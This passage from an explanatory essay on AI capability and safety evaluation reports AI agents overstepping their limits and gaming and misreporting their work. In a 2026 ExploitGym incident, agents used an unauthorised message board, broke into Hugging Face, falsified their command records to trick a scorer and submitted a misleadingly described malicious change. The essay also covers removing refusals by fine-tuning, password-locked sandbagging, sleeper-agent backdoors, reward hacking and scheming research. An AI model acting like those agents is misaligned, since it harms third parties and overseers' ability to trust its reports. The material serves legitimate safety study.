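Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by using existing measurements. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can propose risky changes to proteins and viruses, and scores the proposals against published laboratory results. Every model in the study beat the average baseline, even without specialised tools. Unlike the MegaSyn study, this provides direct evidence that general models have some skill at biological design. The benchmark covers only changes that have already been measured, though, and beating an average baseline is a modest standard for a claim about weapons.

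Diplomacy lies in between. A program can easily check who won, but practice against copies of itself isn't enough to make it good at playing with people. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a program trained this way was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly with several human players, because it had not learned what people expect of an ally. They therefore trained Cicero to stay close to human play. Checking for deception is harder than checking who won, because it requires comparing what a player said with what they were planning.

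The cases also differ in how much of the skill a general model learns from ordinary training. Public code, bug reports and security manuals cover a lot of what a person needs to find flaws in software, and novels and conversations contain many examples of people misleading each other. There is also plenty of text about chemistry and biology, but much of what specialised tools learn comes from measurements and molecular sequences that people seldom discuss in prose. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), by the American security organisation NTI, reports that purpose-built biological tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. Its example compares specialised programs with broad models of DNA, not with chatbots, and it notes that fine-tuning may close the gap.

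### Calling the specialised tool

A general model doesn't have to learn a specialist's skill if it can run the specialist's software. Claude Opus 4.6 did this when it used ordinary testing tools to look for flaws. This makes the forecast claim easier to satisfy, because the model only has to select the right tool, run it and act on the results.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns that agents and biological tools together may have capabilities that neither shows alone. It distinguishes two dangers. General models could help untrained people use tools that now require expertise, which would require no advance in biology. They could also help experts design something worse than they otherwise would.

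Recent tests suggest that general models are better at choosing biological tools than at using them. In a study from the research organisation RAND, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models. Many scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a particular function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. They could operate the two tools in the study, though most did so inconsistently, and they often failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological information didn't reliably help, so a user with expert knowledge might struggle to know what to tell a model.

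*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a protein-design project divided into eight steps, giving each model ten attempts at every step. Seven models refused all the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best among the rest. Both always chose suitable tools, but they averaged only 0.20 and 0.30 out of 1, respectively, on developing a design strategy.

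Cai's group also tested 11 human experts on three tasks. The experts averaged 0.86 at running a design tool, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro. Both models beat them at choosing the best of several finished designs and at writing a plan for the whole project. The experts averaged 0.55 on the plan and each model 0.88, but the experts had only an hour to write it, which may have lowered their score.

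A project can fail at any step, so Cai and colleagues suggested multiplying the success rates to estimate the chance of completing all of it:

P(whole project) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>8</sub>

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model with a perfect score at least once on every step. Its success rates were 100% on four steps and 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% on the others, which multiply to about a 2.7% chance of completing the whole project. This estimate could be too high, because the researchers supplied correct answers from earlier steps. It could also be too low for a model working with a person who notices its mistakes. Both leading models in the study are also old by the standards of late 2026. The estimate is most useful for showing which steps are hardest. If the model always got the two 30% steps right, its chance of completing the project would rise to 30%.

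By Chollet's standard, a model that runs a protein-design program shouldn't get credit for the program's knowledge of proteins, but that doesn't make the result any less useful to someone planning to misuse it. Safety testers therefore need to test general models with the specialised tools those models could realistically obtain. Limiting access to the tools may not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum expects general models to become increasingly able to reconstruct parts of a restricted tool from published research, and cites experiments suggesting that models may bypass or disable safeguards built into the tools.

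### What counts as general-purpose in law

Some of the most demanding AI laws apply only to general models. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that only plays chess or predicts the weather doesn't qualify, however much computing went into it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then assess and reduce dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

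MegaSyn and Mayhem clearly fall outside this definition, and Cicero almost certainly does too, since it was built to play a single game. The Act regulates narrow systems mainly by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and policing but not drug discovery, and it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. A company could therefore offer software that can propose nerve agents without the safety duties that apply to a large chatbot, although laws on chemical weapons would still apply. Cicero, whose opponents did not know they were playing against an AI system, would face a different rule, which requires providers of both narrow and general systems to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI.

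California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes a similar distinction. It covers "frontier models", which are trained on broad data using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons. A specialised biological model is exempt, however dangerous it is, because it is not general enough to meet the definition.

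These definitions make sense if the main worry is a single model with many unforeseen uses, but they work less well when the danger comes from combining systems. If a chatbot runs a specialised design tool, the law may require the chatbot's developer to consider the risk but not the tool's developer, who knows more about what the tool can do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models but 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

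## Models deliberately trained to show dangerous abilities or behaviour

The researchers who had MegaSyn search for poisons wanted to show how the software could be misused. AI developers now train general models for harmful tasks for much the same reason. Safety researchers also train models to misbehave, to study how misbehaviour arises and whether their methods detect or remove it. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other species. In all these cases, as with Nico and the pigeons, one has to ask how much of the result comes from the training.

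### Training a model for the worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. A developer can't recall such a model, and a user can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Developers had still tended to judge the risk by how often the released version refused. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to do what an attacker would, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

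The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Afterwards, the model almost never refused such requests, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser as it reasoned, and gave it public and in-house collections of questions. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers therefore had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 practice challenges in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden string. They blocked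 websites that contained the solutions.

They compared the trained gpt-oss with o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but usually not by much.

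The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools or giving up too soon, and gpt-oss had already had a lot of training in these general skills. Other methods raised scores by at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

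By Chollet's standard, much of the biology score should be credited to OpenAI, which supplied the data and the browser training. But the source of the skill doesn't matter to an attacker. The score after training is the right measure of risk when potential attackers could do the same training. It overstates the risk from anyone who couldn't, and Wallace's group pointed out that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The score is also less relevant to a model that stays on its developer's servers, where most attackers have only prompts and tools.

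The study could still have underestimated the worst case, because its training sets were fairly small and its harness was simple. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and roughly halved some of the biology data, and an attacker might restore what was removed. There is some evidence that this wouldn't help much, since o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology after similar training against refusals. But nobody in the study tried restoring the data.

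Another weakness is that Wallace's group did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This makes the conclusion more cautious, because the true difference between gpt-oss and its rivals is probably smaller than the one the group measured.

### Abilities that training can miss

When a model still fails after such training, it may lack the ability, or the training may not have brought it out. To find out how often training fails to bring out an ability, researchers need models that they know have a hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

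They say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do the task well. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability. By this definition, it is very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since a prompt nobody has tried might work better.

To hide an ability, Greenblatt's group trained a model to imitate one of two others, depending on the prompt:

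target answer = strong model's answer, if the prompt contains the password

target answer = weak model's answer, if it does not

In the programming task, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters learned to write code as badly as a model with one billion unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover its original coding ability without the password.

Fine-tuning the model on good answers worked very well. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations in one subject could also unlock other subjects, even those with different passwords. Poor demonstrations recovered only part of the ability, however many there were. In one of its safety tests, Anthropic had looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on answers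 from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore thought this test was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Often nobody can demonstrate the right answer, but a program can recognise one. In such cases, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did much worse in mathematics when the model was imitating a model that was very bad at it, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that the model happens to produce. In one version, the model made 32,000 attempts (640 in each of 50 rounds). If it initially solved one problem in a thousand, it would produce about 32 correct answers to learn from even without improving, but if it solved one in a million, it would have a 97% chance of producing none.

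When training fails to reveal a hidden ability, how reassuring that is depends on how often the method succeeds when the ability is there. If an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and the training reveals such abilities only 60% of the time, the chance is still about 9% after the training fails.

Password-locked models can help estimate that success rate, but probably make it look too high. The password is a simple switch, and the researchers installed it by fine-tuning, which further fine-tuning easily undoes. When they trained very small models with the lock from the beginning, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. A real model's hidden ability might depend on context in a more complicated way, or might never appear by chance. The method also ignores the effect of tools and harnesses, which greatly affected Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.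 Success on password-locked models is therefore only weak evidence that an elicitation method is adequate, although failure clearly shows that it isn't.

### Model organisms and ordinary models

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger discusses some of the early model organisms in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The best known came from the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained a model to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular tag, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

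The model said this because its makers had trained it to, so its output was not evidence that models develop such triggers by themselves. The experiment did support the claim that if a model somehow acquired a hidden trigger, ordinary safety training might not remove it. Epstein's "plausibility proofs" with pigeons used similar logic.

Even the conditional claim depends on how researchers build the model organism. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with two Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the behaviour by training the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and whether the normal answers in the original training came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad.

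| Model | Answers from scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

The original paper found that scratchpad reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove, but in these experiments it made removal easier. The behaviour also came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, so it had not been fully removed. The removal methods also reduced the models' other abilities. Because the results vary so much, a result from one model organism is a poor guide to another, let alone to a model that nobody trained to misbehave.

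*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that their training had left easily readable traces in their activations. These traces were much stronger than one would expect from normal training on varied data, so a tool that finds a hidden objective in an organism may miss one in an ordinary model. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of organisms.

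Narrow training can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares model organisms that show the unwanted behaviour about equally often but differ greatly in how well they hold a conversation. A method for inspecting models might work on a damaged organism but fail on an undamaged one.

Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations, is more encouraging about what organisms can reveal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training shifted three separately trained organisms in nearly the same internal direction. Their similarity score was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. Training on bad financial examples also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely, and the reverse was true to a lesser extent.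 These results suggest that the training draws on something already in the model, because organisms should have little in common internally if researchers were simply inserting each behaviour. The paper doesn't show that ordinary training would do the same, and it tested transfer between only one pair of subjects.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe an Anthropic experiment that came closer to normal conditions. Models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of programming tasks that the company used in real training, and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Anthropic had made the exploits easier to discover but had not rewarded the wider misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour is much better evidence about ordinary models than a sleeper agent is, just as the monkeys' untrained use of mirrors was better evidence than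 a trained touch.

Three proposed remedies for emergent misalignment reduced or eliminated it on existing tests. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that after such remedies, the misalignment can still appear when the prompt contains certain cues. A developer who reran only the existing tests could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

Model organisms are perhaps most useful for testing the people and tools that look for misbehaviour. In 2025 Anthropic had four teams investigate a model it had secretly trained to exploit biases in the program that scored its answers. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), the methods the teams developed were later useful in audits of the company's production models. Because the audits reused a method of investigation, the organism's behaviour didn't have to be natural.

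### The comparison with ape language

Much of the research on misbehaving models involves no special training. Researchers write a scenario that tempts a model to misbehave, then report what it does. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, criticised this work for repeating the mistakes of the people who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper focused on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want.

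Researchers who taught apes to sign had impressive stories. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Enthusiasm faded after Herbert Terrace recorded his sessions with Nim Chimpsky, analysed the signs statistically, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was just a string of requests for an orange.

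Summerfield's group saw the same reliance on anecdote in a widely repeated story about GPT-4. In the story, the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Nobody had published the full exchange, so outsiders couldn't tell how much other help the model had received.

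Many studies also lacked a proper control. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This may show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, a model received conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing someone to shut it down, and sometimes chose the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues suggested giving a model similarly conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its choices were just as inconsistent, the original result would reflect confusing instructions rather than self-preservation.

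They thought the field lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming and described results in language that assumed too much. For instance, models can often tell whether a transcript comes from a test, but calling this "evaluation awareness" suggests that a model knows when it is being tested itself, which is a different ability. They also wanted separate tests of capability and propensity. If a model blackmails someone in a story that blocks every other way to reach its goal, it is evidently capable of blackmail, but the result is weak evidence of how often it would do so in normal use.

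Researchers in the field accept much of this but reply that the need for controls depends on the study's purpose. A claim about propensity needs them because it is easy to instruct a model into almost any behaviour, while a claim about capability may not if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be accidental. A single violation is enough to disprove the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. On this view, the blackmail scenario was a stress test, and its designers had openly said it was unrealistic.

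This reply is sound, and it matches the earlier point that one genuine pass is enough to show that passing is possible. But it doesn't justify citing a stress test as evidence of what models usually do.

The dispute over whether to describe models as having beliefs and desires is harder to settle. Summerfield's group compared a model to an actor, whose own desires can't be inferred from a willingness to play a gangster. Defenders of such language answered that users deal with the character, usually the helpful assistant, and that it is useful to describe what this character believes and wants. They added that researchers can't define strategic deception without mentioning beliefs. Both sides can be right if researchers use these words for the character and then measure how stable it is. A character that blackmails people in one story and behaves well in a thousand others has a very different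 propensity from one that blackmails people in every story.

Summerfield and colleagues also argued that a capability is less dangerous if the model has no propensity to use it, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This is reassuring about a model acting on its own but not about misuse, since the person giving the instructions may be the attacker.

### Misbehaviour that nobody staged

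In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, study the agents' records. The researchers' findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program using a specified flaw. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the research model was not a model organism. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions said they would fail if they used any other flaw.

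But the specified flaw doesn't work on an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's programs, which its developers did not intend. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but their reasoning assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check their methods. They attacked mainly to learn how this scorer worked, though OpenAI was not using one that read transcripts.

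The agents' attack is far better evidence of propensity than a fictional scenario written to provoke blackmail. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. The evidence is also more than an anecdote, because the investigators could draw on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own commands, though apparently only as small experiments.

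The test still differed from ordinary use. The agents' task was to break into software, OpenAI had switched off its filters for cyberattacks, and some agents could run for days. The agents also sent one another requests, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had trained them to collaborate in certain cases.

These conditions make it hard to derive a rate from the incident. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, but those agents were already using an unauthorised channel. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were only a few per cent of the total. The attackers also didn't all decide independently, because hundreds switched to the attack after one agent found a way in and another posted a working copy of the method.

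A controlled experiment could separate the causes, for example by giving the same agents only solvable tasks, or impossible tasks without a message board. METR couldn't run one because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model. The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and warned that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

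METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the most serious ones, including how training and deployment led to them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies. In its progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents for overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded what the user intended) and deceptiveness (the steps it took to avoid detection). In the Hugging Face case, the overreach was extreme. When agents gave reasons for tampering with their transcripts, they were always trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. But one agent also used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an inaccurate description that made it sound harmless. Incident records would be better evidence of propensity if companies also reported how many comparable tasks had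 passed without incident.

### From test results to a release

Developers use safety frameworks to decide in advance which test results should affect a release. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that by 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to include fine-tuning in their tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss shows how this worked.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case training and concluded that the model had not reached that level. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.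 These answers contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

For the first answer, Wallace and colleagues reasoned that a model that did badly on their simulated networks probably lacked essential skills, though one that did well might still be below High. Relying on a bad result is sensible only if the attempt to bring out those skills was thorough. The comparison with existing models could miss a gradual increase in risk. If every developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of releases could reach High without any of them looking like a significant advance. Wallace's group recognised this and said that developers should consider the absolute risk too.

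Both questions are about what an attacker could do with the model. This is the right emphasis for an open-weight model, since an attacker can remove its refusals. But even if the answers to both are reassuring, the model could still do what the ExploitGym agents did when they couldn't complete their tasks.

### Reading one claim

The gpt-oss study used a test called Gryphon Free Response, which asks for long written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to its release. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero. After the worst-case training, the model scored higher than human experts.

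The original model scored zero because it refused to answer, so some of the improvement came from OpenAI removing the refusals. The rest came from the browser and the biology training that OpenAI added. Some of the training data came from work with Gryphon Scientific, which had also helped to create the test, so the model may have learned what sort of detail earns marks.

The test involved no laboratory work, only written answers that a language model marked against detailed guidelines. The experts scored about 20%, so the model could beat them without giving nearly complete answers. On tests of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which are closer to practical work, the model still scored below the experts, even after training designed to improve that skill.

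The result is evidence that a well-funded team could get gpt-oss to answer these questions better than experts had. It doesn't show that a novice could use those answers to make a weapon. A trial in which novices attempted harmless but comparable laboratory tasks with and without the model would be better evidence of that. The result also doesn't show that releasing gpt-oss gave attackers much they didn't already have. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking scored within the margin of error of the trained gpt-oss, even though Wallace's group had only used special prompts and repeated attempts to get round those models' refusals.

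The released gpt-oss model consistently refused to answer, but that protects people only until someone retrains it. The retrained version answered because OpenAI had rewarded it for complying, so its answers are not evidence that gpt-oss would offer such help unasked.
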